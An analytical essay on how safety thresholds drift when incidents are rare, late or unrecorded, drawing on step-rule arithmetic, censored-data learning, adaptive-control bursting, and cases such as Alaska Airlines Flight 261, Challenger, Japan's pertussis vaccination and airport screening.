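| 1 | 99 | 1% |

Suppose a manager loosens a threshold by one step after each quiet quarter and tightens it by four steps after each quarter with a recorded incident. This leads to a recorded incident in one quarter out of five, though the manager may think the rule is cautious. To bring the frequency down to 1%, the manager has to tighten by 99 steps after each incident, which undoes almost 25 years of loosening.

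Incident severity doesn't appear in the formula. A company whose incidents cost $10,000 and one whose incidents cost $10 million will both eventually have incidents in one quarter out of five if they use steps of 1 and 4. The hazard affects only where the threshold settles. If there are fewer attackers, the rule loosens the threshold until incidents are as frequent as before, so the fall in attacks leads to fewer blocked users but no lasting gain in safety.

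Poor recording also makes the rule more permissive. If staff record an incident in only half of the quarters that have one, the rule holds the recorded frequency at 20% while the true frequency is 40%. If a service would record incidents in fewer than 20% of quarters even without a filter, the rule has no balance point and will, on average, keep loosening the threshold until the filter is off.

Psychologists use the same arithmetic to measure hearing with a weighted up-down staircase. They make a sound fainter by a small step after each correct answer and louder by a larger step after each mistake. If the larger step is three times the smaller one, the volume settles where the listener answers correctly 75% of the time. The method works well because mistakes are harmless, the listener answers at once, and a session can include many trials, but a safety team may have none of these advantages.

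### Late reports and catastrophic first incidents

Suppose news of an incident takes four quarters to reach the person who sets the threshold. In the meantime, that person may loosen it four more times, each time after a quarter that looked quiet. If each loosening moves the threshold by 1 and each tightening moves it by 4, those four loosenings cancel the first tightening.

The delay also turns small adjustments into large swings. In the hypothetical example in the next table, a higher setting is looser, and an incident happens in every quarter spent above 30 and in none spent at 30 or below. Both operators loosen by 1 and tighten by 4, but one learns each quarter's outcome four quarters late.

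| | Prompt reports | Reports four quarters late |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the threshold | 27 to 31 | 11 to 35 |
| Consecutive quarters with an incident | 1 | 6 |
| Length of one full cycle | 5 quarters | 30 quarters |
| Quarters with an incident | 20% | 20% |

With late reports, the threshold rises past 30 to 35 before the first report arrives. Reports from six bad quarters then come in one after another, and the operator keeps tightening long after the problem has ended. The threshold falls to 11, far stricter than necessary, and takes almost five years to return to 30. The average frequency of incidents is the same for both operators, so a long-run average would hide the difference. If looser settings also cause worse incidents, late reports increase the total harm.

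A step rule has a more basic weakness when a single incident could be catastrophic, because it finds the limit by crossing it. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% in the first quarter and each loosening adds another 0.1 percentage points. An operator who loosens after every quiet quarter has a 56% chance of a catastrophe within ten years, compared with about 4% if the threshold stayed at its first setting. Increasing b from 4 to 99 would not reduce the 56%, because b has no effect until the first incident, which here is the catastrophe.

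### Mistakes that nobody gets to correct

The rules described so far loosen the threshold in response to a lack of incidents. Missing labels can also push it towards strictness, depending on how the analyst treats blocked cases. Counting them as harmless tends to loosen the threshold, but an analyst who leaves them out and learns only from allowed cases cannot find out which blocks were mistakes.

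Organisation theorists call the resulting bias the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001) argue in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* that learners who repeat what has worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are. Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that people keep choosing an option they overrate, which exposes the error, but stop choosing one they underrate and so don't discover their mistake.

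For example, a filter might handle many types of request, each of which arrives 100 times a month. The operator reviews the latest month and permanently blocks any type for which more than 2% of requests proved harmful. A type with a true harm rate of 1% should stay open, but by chance at least three of its 100 requests will be harmful in about 8% of months. After a year of monthly reviews, the operator will have blocked 63% of such types, and a blocked type produces no further data that could show the block was a mistake.

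The opposite mistake, undeserved trust, doesn't last. If a type has a true harm rate of 4%, the operator has a 23% chance of missing it in the first month but will probably catch it in the second. The reviews therefore correct undeserved trust but not undeserved suspicion, even though the same cut-off applies to all types.

Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias. If the operator in the example waited for 1,000 requests before judging a type, fewer than 0.2% of the acceptable types would end up blocked. But a type with a 4% harm rate would then cause about 40 harmful requests before the decision instead of four. Denrell and March caution that this kind of protection also increases the chance of staying with a bad option. Allowing a few requests of a suspect type, instead of none, only partly helps. Denrell shows that the bias persists when learners sample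 an unpromising option less often rather than abandoning it.

### Retraining on the accepted cases

Valdrighi and colleagues prove that this kind of learning can go as wrong as the range of possible models allows. In their example, all loan applicants would repay, but 90% of them have the feature x = −1 and 10% have x = 1. The lender gives each applicant the score θx, where training adjusts θ between 0 and some maximum B, and accepts anyone with a score of at least zero.

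1. If θ = 0, every applicant scores zero and the lender accepts them all. Training on everyone's outcomes would choose this value.
2. If θ starts even slightly above zero, the lender accepts only applicants with x = 1.
3. All of those applicants repay, and the model fits their repayments better the larger θ is. Retraining therefore raises θ to B.
4. Applicants with x = −1 now have lower scores than before. The lender still has no repayment data on them, so further retraining leaves θ at B.

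The lender permanently rejects 90% of applicants, all of whom would have repaid. Since B can be any positive number, the retrained model can be arbitrarily far from the right one. The applicants don't react to the model, so the error comes entirely from the missing outcomes. This example is an extreme case chosen to prove what can happen, and it doesn't measure how large the error usually is. A filter that engineers retrain on allowed requests has the same structure, with harmless blocked requests in place of the rejected applicants.

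Valdrighi and colleagues propose a remedy that uses the features of rejected applicants, which the lender does have. The lender sets a lowest and highest plausible chance of repayment for each rejected applicant, and training penalises the model for the worst case in that range. This limits how far each update can be from the one that full information would have produced. The limit is tighter when the lender rejects fewer people or can narrow the range. In simulated lending experiments, the method came close to retraining with every outcome known. However, it needs outside knowledge to be useful, because a range from 0% to 100% gives no information about who would repay.

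### The censoring trap

Dropping the hidden cases can also leave too little protection. In *Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring*, Chen, Huang and Liu (2026) study companies that run generative AI models and have to decide how much computing capacity to provide. A company sees exactly how much its customers wanted only if demand stays within capacity; otherwise, it knows only that it ran out. The hidden observations are therefore the highest ones, and leaving them out makes demand look lower than it is, so the company may provide too little capacity to prevent shortages.

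Suppose the company sets capacity A equal to its estimate of average demand D, and gives the new, incomplete data a weight of ρ. Its next estimate is

(1 − ρ)E[D] + ρE[D | D ≤ A]

Average demand on days without a shortage is below the true average whenever demand sometimes exceeds capacity, so an estimate updated with only those days falls even if it was correct to begin with. If demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, its true average is 50. With capacity at 50, the days without a shortage have an average demand of 25. If a company resets capacity to each new estimate, giving equal weight to these days and to complete historical data lowers the estimate to 37.5, then to 34.4, until it settles near 33.3. Ignoring the historical data lowers the estimate to 25, then to 12.5, and on towards zero, even though the company calculates each estimate correctly from the data it chose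 to keep.

Chen and colleagues built a system that learns from shortages instead of skipping them. It estimates how far demand probably exceeded capacity, and assumes a larger excess with each consecutive shortage. It also uses a step rule for quick corrections, raising capacity after a shortage and lowering it after a surplus. They tested the system in simulations based on recorded demand from Alibaba, with capacity scaled from 0 to 1.

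On one record of memory use, the full system's average error was 0.0104, compared with 0.0637 for a version that set its safety margin from the visible errors alone. The total penalty for shortages and surpluses, with shortages weighted twice as heavily, was 2.4 for the full system and 33.1 for that version. The weaker version had also skipped a stage of training, so the comparison overstates the effect of correcting for hidden demand alone. In a fairer test, removing only the learning signal from shortages increased the average error by 55% to 115% across the three records. On one record, a version with a different forecasting model had a lower total penalty than the full system.

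This company at least knows when a shortage has happened, though not how large it was. A safety team that loosens a filter may not learn that any harm occurred, so it can have even less warning of a similar trap.

### Calm systems and sudden failures

Engineers have studied a related problem since the 1980s in adaptive control, where a controller learns about a machine while running it. A controller that works well keeps the machine steady, and a steady machine produces little information about how it would respond to a change.

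Consider a heater that warms a room by 2 degrees for each unit of power. The controller has to learn this figure, called the gain. When the room is e degrees too cold, it adds e divided by its estimate of the gain, ĝ. The remaining error is

e(1 − 2/ĝ)

If the estimate is correct, the error disappears in one step. While the room stays at the right temperature, the controller hardly changes the power, so most of the small temperature changes it measures come from draughts. If it keeps updating its estimate from those changes, the estimate wanders. Once ĝ falls below 1, half of the true value, each correction makes the error larger. At an estimate of 0.8, an error of 1 degree becomes −1.5, then 2.25, then about −3.4. These swings provide clear data about the heater, so the estimate recovers and the temperature settles until the estimate wanders again.

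This pattern is called bursting. *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) showed that several well-known estimation methods could produce it. "Persistency of excitation" means that the plant's signals keep varying enough to reveal every quantity the controller must learn. According to *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021), the estimates converge on the true values if this condition holds. If it doesn't, they may not converge, and disturbances can make them drift until the system bursts. *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) includes bursting among the failures that engineers had to explain and prevent before people could trust the technology.

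Recent papers still address this problem. *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression* (2026) covers controllers that damp vibrations in flexible structures. Their parameter estimates can start to drift after the controllers have damped the vibration, so the paper's solution is to stop updating the estimates once recent vibration falls below a chosen level. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) describes the four older remedies at the top of this table.

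| Remedy | What the controller does | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Dead zone | Updates its estimates only when the error exceeds a set size | Learns nothing from smaller errors |
| Projection | Keeps each estimate within fixed limits | Estimates can still wander inside the limits |
| Sigma-modification, a form of leakage | Constantly pulls the estimates back towards a chosen value | Can bias estimates that were correct |
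| E-modification | Pulls them back in proportion to the error | The pull fades when the system is calm |
| Freezing | Stops updating while performance is good | Estimates go out of date if the plant changes |
| Added excitation | Deliberately varies the input | Disturbs the plant |

For a safety threshold, a dead zone means that a quiet quarter does not change the setting, and projection means that no run of quiet quarters can loosen it past a fixed limit. Only added excitation produces new information about the hazard. For a filter, that could mean test attacks or a hold-out, a small sample of cases that the operator exempts from the filter.

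*Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence* (2026) proves that a controller can reduce its test signal, or excitation, as its uncertainty falls and still learn the true values. If the uncertainty stopped falling before it reached zero, the test signal would stop shrinking too and would keep supplying information, which would reduce the uncertainty further. The uncertainty therefore has to approach zero. This proof assumes that the quantities being learned stay the same, so it would not justify ending tests of a filter whose attackers keep changing their methods.

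Bursting also becomes visible sooner than a safety failure. The room's temperature reveals the bad estimate within a few steps, while a misuse victim may take a year to report harm or never report it. The following table shows when each path is likely.

| Path of the threshold | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|
| Drifts looser | Analysts mistake prevented harm for a low hazard, or operators loosen after every quiet period, while harms are too rare or too poorly recorded to reverse the trend |
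| Drifts stricter | Operators learn only from allowed cases, react to small samples and never re-examine what they block |
| Settles at a steady level | Updates are small compared with the effect they cause, and reports are prompt and complete; the level may still be a bad one |
| Swings between loose and strict | Operators react strongly to the latest count and ignore earlier ones, or reports arrive late |
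| Stays calm, then fails suddenly | The control works well, so the data contain little information, but the operator keeps updating from noise |

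## Safety controls loosened after quiet years in other industries

Airlines, NASA and Japan's health authorities have all loosened safety controls after periods with little visible harm, and people later died in ways that the earlier controls might have prevented. Investigators have studied these cases closely enough to check whether the lack of incidents misled anyone.

### Maintaining aircraft without failure data

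Aviation rules from the 1930s required airlines to overhaul instruments and accessories often enough to keep them working. Under this "hard time" approach, mechanics overhaul or scrap a part at a fixed age, whatever its condition. *Nowlan and Heap's reliability-based maintenance method* (Zwingelstein, 2015) describes it as the standard until the 1960s.

Choosing the right age is difficult because of the Resnikoff conundrum, named after the mathematician Howard Resnikoff, who described it in 1978. The designer of a maintenance programme most needs data on critical failures, the ones that can kill people. But a programme that produces such data has already failed, and no airline would accept deaths in order to collect it. The designer therefore has to write the programme without any experience of the failures it is meant to prevent.

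*Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978), written by two United Airlines maintenance managers for the US Department of Defense, is the best-known answer to this problem. It starts from the consequences of each failure. If a failure could kill people and no maintenance task makes it rare enough, the manufacturer has to redesign the part. If nobody knows how a part will behave, the designer assumes the worse outcome until there is evidence.

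That evidence comes from watching parts deteriorate. A crack or metal particles in the oil can show that a part is on its way to failing, and a mechanic who removes it at that stage learns about the hazard without an accident. Nowlan and Heap combine this with "age exploration". The airline starts with a short interval and inspects the parts with the most flying hours. It lengthens the interval only if those parts are still in good condition, so parts in the rest of the fleet always have fewer hours than the ones already inspected.

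Airlines loosened many controls in this period with good reason. Nowlan and Heap found that only 11% of components had an age beyond which they became markedly more likely to fail. Overhauling the others at a fixed age prevented few failures, so the airlines lost little by stopping. The first maintenance programme for the Douglas DC-8 airliner scheduled overhauls for 339 items, while the programme for the later DC-10 scheduled them for seven. Nowlan and Heap report that such cuts did not reduce reliability. Airlines could learn this from their own records because most of the failures were common and survivable.

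### Alaska Airlines Flight 261

On January 31, 2000, an Alaska Airlines MD-83 crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people aboard. On this type of aircraft, a jackscrew tilts the horizontal part of the tail. The jackscrew is a long steel screw that turns inside a softer bronze nut. About 90% of the thickness of the nut's threads had worn away before the rest sheared off, and the pilots lost control.

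Two controls should have prevented this. Mechanics lubricated the jackscrew to slow the wear and, less often, measured the gap between screw and nut (the end play) to see how much wear had occurred. The threshold for each control was an interval, and a longer interval was a looser setting. The table tracks both controls using the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean* (2003).

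| Year | Flight hours between lubrications | Time between wear checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 flight hours |
| 1987 | 500 | 5,000 flight hours |
| 1988 | 1,000 | 26 months (about 6,400 flight hours) |
| 1991 | 1,200 | 26 months |
| 1994 | 1,600 | 26 months |
| 1996 | about 2,550 (8 months) | 30 months (about 9,550 flight hours) |
| 2000, after the crash | 650 | 2,000 flight hours |

Part of the loosening happened without anyone deciding on it. A jackscrew wears as the aircraft flies, but from 1988 the airline set the time between wear checks in months, and its aircraft were flying more hours each month. At the 1996 rate of use, the old interval of 26 months amounted to about 8,300 flight hours. More than half of the increase from 6,400 to 9,550 hours therefore came from heavier use of the aircraft, and the rest came from adding four months to the interval.

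Alaska Airlines said its lubrication interval reflected "demonstrated reliability", according to The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000). The jackscrew wear check is the clearest example of how it applied this reasoning. In 1996 the airline wanted to lengthen the interval for a package of heavy maintenance, which included the wear check at every second visit. It reviewed the defects that mechanics had found on five of its 40 or so aircraft. Two lubrication tasks elsewhere on the aircraft had a history of problems, so the airline took them out of the package and gave them shorter intervals. The wear check had no such history, and the airline lengthened its interval with the rest without analysing it separately.

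The history was missing partly because, until July 2000, the rules did not require mechanics to record end-play measurements that fell within the limits. A nut that had worn almost to the limit since its last check could have the same record as one that had hardly worn at all. The NTSB concluded that "the absence of maintenance history should not be considered adequate justification" for checking a critical part less often.

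The five-aircraft sample did not include older warnings. In 1967 the manufacturer, Douglas, reported that six jackscrews on the closely related DC-9 were wearing at 5.6 to 7.3 thousandths of an inch per 1,000 flight hours, when it had expected about one thousandth. It changed the materials and introduced the wear check. In 1984 it reported that three more jackscrews had worn out in under 6,000 hours, and reminded airlines to lubricate them every 600 hours.

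Investigators could not establish what evidence, if any, Alaska had presented to justify lengthening the lubrication interval in 1988, 1991 and 1994, so a quiet record may or may not have been the reason. In 1996 the airline cited the manufacturer's new recommendation of 3,600 hours. An official of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, testified that reliability data from airlines and the manufacturer supported that figure. But the group that chose it had not considered the earlier recommendation of 600 to 900 hours, and the engineers responsible for the design did not know about the change. Once the figure was in the manufacturer's document, an airline could cite it as independent support for loosening its own schedule.

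The last wear check on the accident aircraft, in September 1997, first gave a reading of 0.040 inches, the permitted maximum. A mechanic and an inspector planned to replace the nut, but a later shift measured again, got 0.033 five times and returned the aircraft to service. The NTSB found this way of measuring wear very unreliable. The next check was due in March 2000, two months after the crash. Under the manufacturer's recommended interval of 7,000 or 7,200 hours, mechanics would have measured the nut again at least 1,800 flight hours before the crash.

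The NTSB found that insufficient lubrication caused the nut's wear and that the two extended intervals contributed to it. FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83* adds that dry residue had plugged the grease passage to the threads. Boeing's *Alaska Airlines Flight 261 Submission* also blames poor lubrication combined with the airline's long inspection interval, though by then the manufacturer recommended lubricating even less often than Alaska did. Longer intervals alone did not wear out the nut. On most of Alaska's aircraft, the grease lasted the full 2,550 hours.

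The longer interval removed the fleet's tolerance for mistakes. Suppose grease works for 2,550 hours and mechanics botch one lubrication in ten. On a 500-hour schedule, the screw runs dry only if they botch five in a row, which has a 1 in 100,000 chance if the mistakes are independent. On a 2,550-hour schedule, one mistake is enough. Real mistakes are rarely independent, since a plugged passage or a badly trained mechanic can spoil several lubrications in a row, so the true difference is smaller. Even so, frequent lubrication had probably been hiding the effects of poor lubrication. In this respect the accident fits the pattern of suppressed outcomes, because an airline that looked only at worn-out nuts would have seen little reason for such a short interval.

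### The Space Shuttle's O-rings

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the Space Shuttle's booster rockets against hot gas. The design did not allow for any erosion of the rings, but inspectors checking recovered boosters sometimes found that gas had eroded a ring or blown past it. In 1985 NASA imposed a formal constraint on launches because of this damage, then waived it before every flight up to Challenger's last. On January 28, 1986, a joint failed and Challenger broke apart, killing its crew of seven.

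According to an account from the University of Waterloo, officials considered the damage acceptable because gas had eroded the rings by no more than a third of their radius on earlier flights, and experiments suggested that a ring would fail only after losing a full radius. They called this a "safety factor of three". The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, objected that engineers use the term for spare strength in a design that behaves as expected. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under a normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. Officials could not be sure that erosion on the next flight would stop at a third of the radius, because nobody fully understood why the rings were eroding.

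NASA also had more confidence in the Shuttle than its flight record supported. Los Angeles Times' *Going Back to Space Is Still a Roll of the Dice* reports that the agency declared the Shuttle "fully operational" after only four launches. With no losses in four flights, the upper 95% confidence limit on the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight is 53%. After the 24 successful flights before the Challenger disaster, the limit was still about 12%.

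Organisation researchers William Starbuck and Frances Milliken offered a general explanation in a 1988 paper subtitled *Fine-Tuning the Odds until Something Breaks*. Engineers add margins because they don't know exactly how much strength or testing a system needs. Each success makes the margin look larger than necessary, and managers short of money or time trim it. If the next attempt also succeeds, they have a reason to trim again, much like an operator who loosens a threshold one step after every quiet quarter.

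The sociologist Diane Vaughan placed the emphasis differently in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She studied documents from the years before the accident and found few managers who broke rules. Engineers noticed each new kind of damage, reported it, analysed it and formally accepted the risk, and the accepted damage became the baseline for judging the next case. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Her account explains better than Starbuck and Milliken's how careful people could take part, but both rely heavily on a case whose outcome the researchers already knew. By 1985, NASA and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had also begun work on a stronger joint, so accepting the erosion was not their only response.

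The best-known mistake in the case was judging the effect of temperature from selected data. The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers warned that cold might stiffen the O-rings. The forecast was far below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. But one of the warmest flights, at 75°F, had also suffered damage, so temperature did not seem to explain the problem. *Challenger*, a statistics handout by Cherry, uses the episode to show how people can misjudge a trend when they look at only part of the data. Of the 23 earlier flights with recovered boosters, seven had damaged O-rings. A plot of those seven alone shows no clear relationship with temperature, but one appears when the 16 undamaged flights are included.

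| Temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 65°F | 4 | 4 |
| 65°F or above | 19 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 0.4%. Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, whose 1989 analysis Cherry draws on, estimated at least a 13% chance that a joint would fail catastrophically at 31°F, Challenger's launch temperature. The exact figure is uncertain because their calculation extends the trend 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight, but the risk clearly rose as temperature fell.

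Popular accounts often say the engineers drew the seven-flight plot that night. The plot appeared in the commission's report, and Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later disputed accounts of what he and his colleagues had plotted or could have plotted with the data they had.

Challenger is a poor example of suppressed outcomes, because crews had recovered the damaged rings and engineers had recorded them. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, through chance or a last remaining barrier. People had evidence of danger but treated near misses as proof that the barrier was strong enough. Laboratory experiments have since found a similar tendency. The analysts also left out the undamaged flights, which is the reverse of the usual problem, where bad outcomes are missing.

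### Whooping cough in Japan

In 1974 about 80% of Japanese children received a vaccine against whooping cough (pertussis). Doctors reported 393 cases that year and no deaths. Then two infants died within a day of receiving the combined vaccine against diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus. Nobody had shown that the vaccine killed them, but the government suspended pertussis vaccination early in 1975. It resumed the programme a few months later but raised the starting age from three months to two years.

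By 1976 only about 10% of infants were getting the whooping cough vaccine. In 1979 an epidemic caused more than 13,000 reported cases and 41 deaths. The higher starting age for vaccination had left babies unprotected at the age when the disease is most likely to kill them.

This case closely fits the idea of a suppressed outcome. Vaccination had made the disease so rare that parents and officials seldom saw it, and some people argued that the country no longer needed the vaccine. But the low number of cases alone did not start the change. The possible side effects were sudden, visible and easy to connect with an injection, while nobody could identify the children whose deaths vaccination had prevented. If the same two infants had died in a year with thousands of whooping cough cases, the government might have chosen differently.

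A comparison of two years could exaggerate the effect, because whooping cough comes in waves every few years and doctors may report more cases during an epidemic. *Impact of anti-vaccine movements on pertussis control* (Gangarosa et al., 1998) provided stronger evidence by comparing countries that had kept vaccination high, such as Hungary, Poland and the United States, with countries where opposition had disrupted it, including Japan, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Whooping cough was 10 to 100 times less common in the countries with high coverage. The countries also differed in other ways, including how doctors diagnosed and counted cases, but differences in counting are unlikely to explain such a large gap in so many places.

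The epidemic peaked four years after the suspension, because susceptible children accumulate gradually. A review after the first year would have missed most of the damage. In 1981 Japan introduced a purified vaccine with fewer side effects than the old one, and cases fell again.

### Clozapine tests and airport rules

Some controls stay strict after the case for them has weakened. Clozapine is an antipsychotic drug for patients whom other medicines have not helped. In a small share of patients it destroys neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacteria, and several patients in Finland died of this in 1975. When the US Food and Drug Administration approved the drug in 1989, it required regular blood tests. Doctors and pharmacies later had to join a national safety programme that tied the supply of clozapine to the test results.

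In November 2024 the agency's outside advisers voted 14 to 1 that the programme was no longer necessary for safe use. The agency stopped enforcing it in February 2025 and formally ended it later that year. It said the risk still existed, but the programme was no longer needed to keep the drug's benefits greater than its risks. It also expected that ending the programme would make the drug easier for patients to get. The agency still recommends the blood tests but no longer enforces them.

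Blood tests are better evidence for such a decision than a low number of deaths, because they show the danger before anyone becomes ill. Northwood and colleagues (2024) traced the risk over time in test results from more than 26,000 patients in Australia and New Zealand. Among patients new to the drug, the weekly rate of serious neutrophil loss that ended treatment peaked at 0.128% in the ninth week and fell to about 0.001% by the end of the second year. Monitoring for life at the same intensity therefore prevents far less harm per test than monitoring in the first months. Nowlan and Heap wanted the same kind of evidence from worn parts. These results do not show the effect of ending the US programme, which will depend on how many doctors keep testing once pharmacies no longer require it.

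Airport rules are harder to judge because checkpoints seldom measure the hazard. For years, airline staff in the United States asked passengers whether they had packed their own bags and whether a stranger had given them anything to carry. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) dropped the questions in 2002, saying they had never prevented a bombing or hijacking. That was probably a sensible decision, but the TSA's reasoning didn't account for anyone the questions deterred.

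The rule on shoes lasted longer. A passenger tried to set off a bomb in his shoe in December 2001, and from 2006 the TSA made nearly everyone remove their shoes for screening. It ended the general requirement in July 2025, citing better technology and other layers of security. No shoe bomb had exploded on an American flight in the meantime. If 800 million passengers a year each spent a minute removing their shoes, that would add up to about 13 million hours a year. But officials could not tell from the absence of attacks when to drop the rule, and anyone who dropped it would risk being blamed for the next attack.

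Covert tests measure checkpoint performance more directly than years without attacks do. In 2015 American news organisations reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or weapons past TSA screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. If screeners missed real attackers at anywhere near that rate, the absence of bombings must have come mainly from few attempts, deterrence or security elsewhere. The investigators did not test shoes alone, and attackers may have believed that screening was much better than it was. The tests still rule out the simplest defence of the rules, that screeners were catching a steady stream of bombs.

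### How often loosening does harm

Researchers chose to study Alaska 261 and Challenger because people died. Loosened controls may be very common in the history of such accidents, but a manager can't infer from this how often loosening leads to an accident. Suppose 1,000 operators loosen a control and five have an accident, while 1,000 others leave it alone and one has an accident. Investigators who study all six accidents will find a loosened control in five, or 83%. Yet 99.5% of the operators who loosened the control had no accident. Loosening also made an accident five times as likely, which no one could calculate from the six accident reports alone.

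A proper estimate would need a list of relaxations, compiled before anyone knew the outcomes, and a comparison with similar operators who made no change. No such list seems to exist for safety controls in general. A list for aviation would be long, since The Seattle Times reports that when airlines change their maintenance schedules, it is usually to lengthen the intervals, and that bigger airlines push harder for this because small changes save them more money.

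Unlike most accident studies, the newspaper's survey after the Alaska crash includes airlines that had not had a crash. The FAA had ordered urgent inspections of jackscrews on more than 1,100 aircraft. The newspaper gives a lubrication interval and a fleet size for four of the airlines.

| Airline | Flight hours between lubrications | Aircraft of this type | Aircraft with reportable problems |
|---|---|---|---|
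| Airborne Express | 500 | 73 | 0 |
| Hawaiian | 1,000 | 15 | 3 |
| Alaska | 2,500 | 34 | 6 |
| US Airways | 2,500 | 62 | 0 |

US Airways had loosened its schedule as much as Alaska had, but its aircraft showed no sign of damage. If the two airlines' aircraft had been equally likely to have problems, the chance of all six affected aircraft being Alaska's would have been about 0.15%. The interval alone therefore can't explain the difference, which fits the later finding that Alaska's mechanics had lubricated some jackscrews badly.

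This comparison is weaker than the calculation suggests, because a reportable problem could be anything from grit in the grease to a failed wear test. The NTSB later identified only two other Alaska jackscrews that had worn unusually fast, and it linked fast wear on two of Hawaiian's to abrasive material from grit-blasting. Finding no problems in 62 aircraft is also consistent with an underlying problem rate of up to about 5%. US Airways might have had skilled mechanics, good luck or both, and an inspection on one date can't show whether its margin was large enough to allow for a mistake.

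The cuts in scheduled overhauls that Nowlan and Heap describe are better evidence that loosening can be safe, since they cover hundreds of items. But engineers had first studied how those items failed and what the consequences of a failure would be, so the success of these cuts is weak evidence that operators can safely loosen a control only because nothing has happened.

### Rasmussen's moving boundary

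The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) that normal work tends to produce such loosening. He pictured an organisation's daily activity as a point moving inside three boundaries, beyond which the organisation loses too much money to survive, its staff have more work than they can bear, or accidents happen. Managers trying to avoid financial failure and workers trying to save effort both tend to move the point towards the accident boundary, while safety campaigns push it the other way.

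Safety controls can loosen without anyone intending it. People try many small changes in how they work and keep the ones that save time or money. Rasmussen thought that systems with several layers of protection were especially prone to this, because weakening one layer has no visible effect while the others hold, and each group sees only its own layer. At Alaska Airlines, one set of decisions reduced lubrication and another delayed the check that would have found the wear. Each decision looked safer if the other control was working.

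The objection is that almost any history can fit this picture. Nobody knows where the accident boundary lies until an organisation crosses it, so an accident seems to confirm the drift, and a safe decade may only mean that the organisation hasn't reached the boundary yet. Investigators who know that an accident happened can also pick out the decisions that led towards it and overlook those that led away from it. If a theory allows for pressure in both directions, its users need a way to predict which will be stronger.

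Part of Rasmussen's account can be tested, because some safety margins can be measured. Researchers could record maintenance intervals, staffing or spare capacity at many organisations before anything goes wrong, then see whether the margins shrink on average and whether the organisations that lose the most have more accidents. Alaska Airlines lengthened its lubrication interval on four occasions between 1988 and 1996, which is consistent with Rasmussen's account, but in 1987 it had shortened the interval from 700 hours to 500.

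## How people judge risk when incidents are rare

Before a threshold is changed, someone usually has to judge the danger from the incident record. That judgement can be wrong even when the record is accurate, and experiments have found errors in both directions. People relax after lucky escapes and overlook rare targets, but they also begin to see threats in harmless cases and overreact to vivid events.

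### Near misses that look like successes

NASA officials were reassured when damaged O-rings held on shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) tested whether other people reason the same way. Students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the near-miss manager about the same as the successful one, and very differently from the one whose mission failed.

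Further experiments measured how people acted on near-miss information. In one, everyone saw the same failure data, but only one group read an extra paragraph about near misses. In another, students made operating decisions day by day and could consult payoffs and estimates of wheel damage. People with near-miss information chose riskier options. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that these people felt safer without necessarily believing that a failure had become less likely. A committee could therefore read a correct risk estimate and still become less cautious.

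Some reassurance can be reasonable. Suppose an engineer thinks a damaged seal fails either 20% or 60% of the time, with both rates equally likely, for an average of 40%. If one damaged seal then holds, the engineer should lower that average to 33%. But if the engineer hadn't known that seals could get damaged, the same event should raise their estimate of the overall danger.

How people respond to a near miss also depends on how they describe it to themselves. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, pointed to a later paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, whose experiments included decisions about hurricanes and oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risk, while people who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The first reading seems to come more naturally, since people are much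 more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming, according to AIHA's *interpreting near misses*, an article for workplace safety professionals. Managers can influence this, though. In a study of NASA co-written by the business professor Peter Madsen and reported by Design World, people recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency.

### Searching for rare targets

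A reviewer who looks through logs for signs of misuse has a different task. Psychologists call it visual search when people do it with pictures. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. This is called the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence means the share of cases that contain a target.

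Experts also miss more when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with visible cancers and 50 normal ones to the routine work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms they read showed cancer, and they missed 15 of the 50 added cancers, or 30%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers on average. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The two settings differed in more than prevalence, but if anything the radiologists should have tried harder in the clinic, where they believed real patients were waiting for results.

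Airport screeners showed the same pattern in an experiment described in Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. They checked X-rays of five sets of bags for guns, knives and bombs, and did better on the fourth set, the only one in which such items were common. Some of the improvement carried over to the last set. Detection may become much worse when targets are extremely rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a luggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

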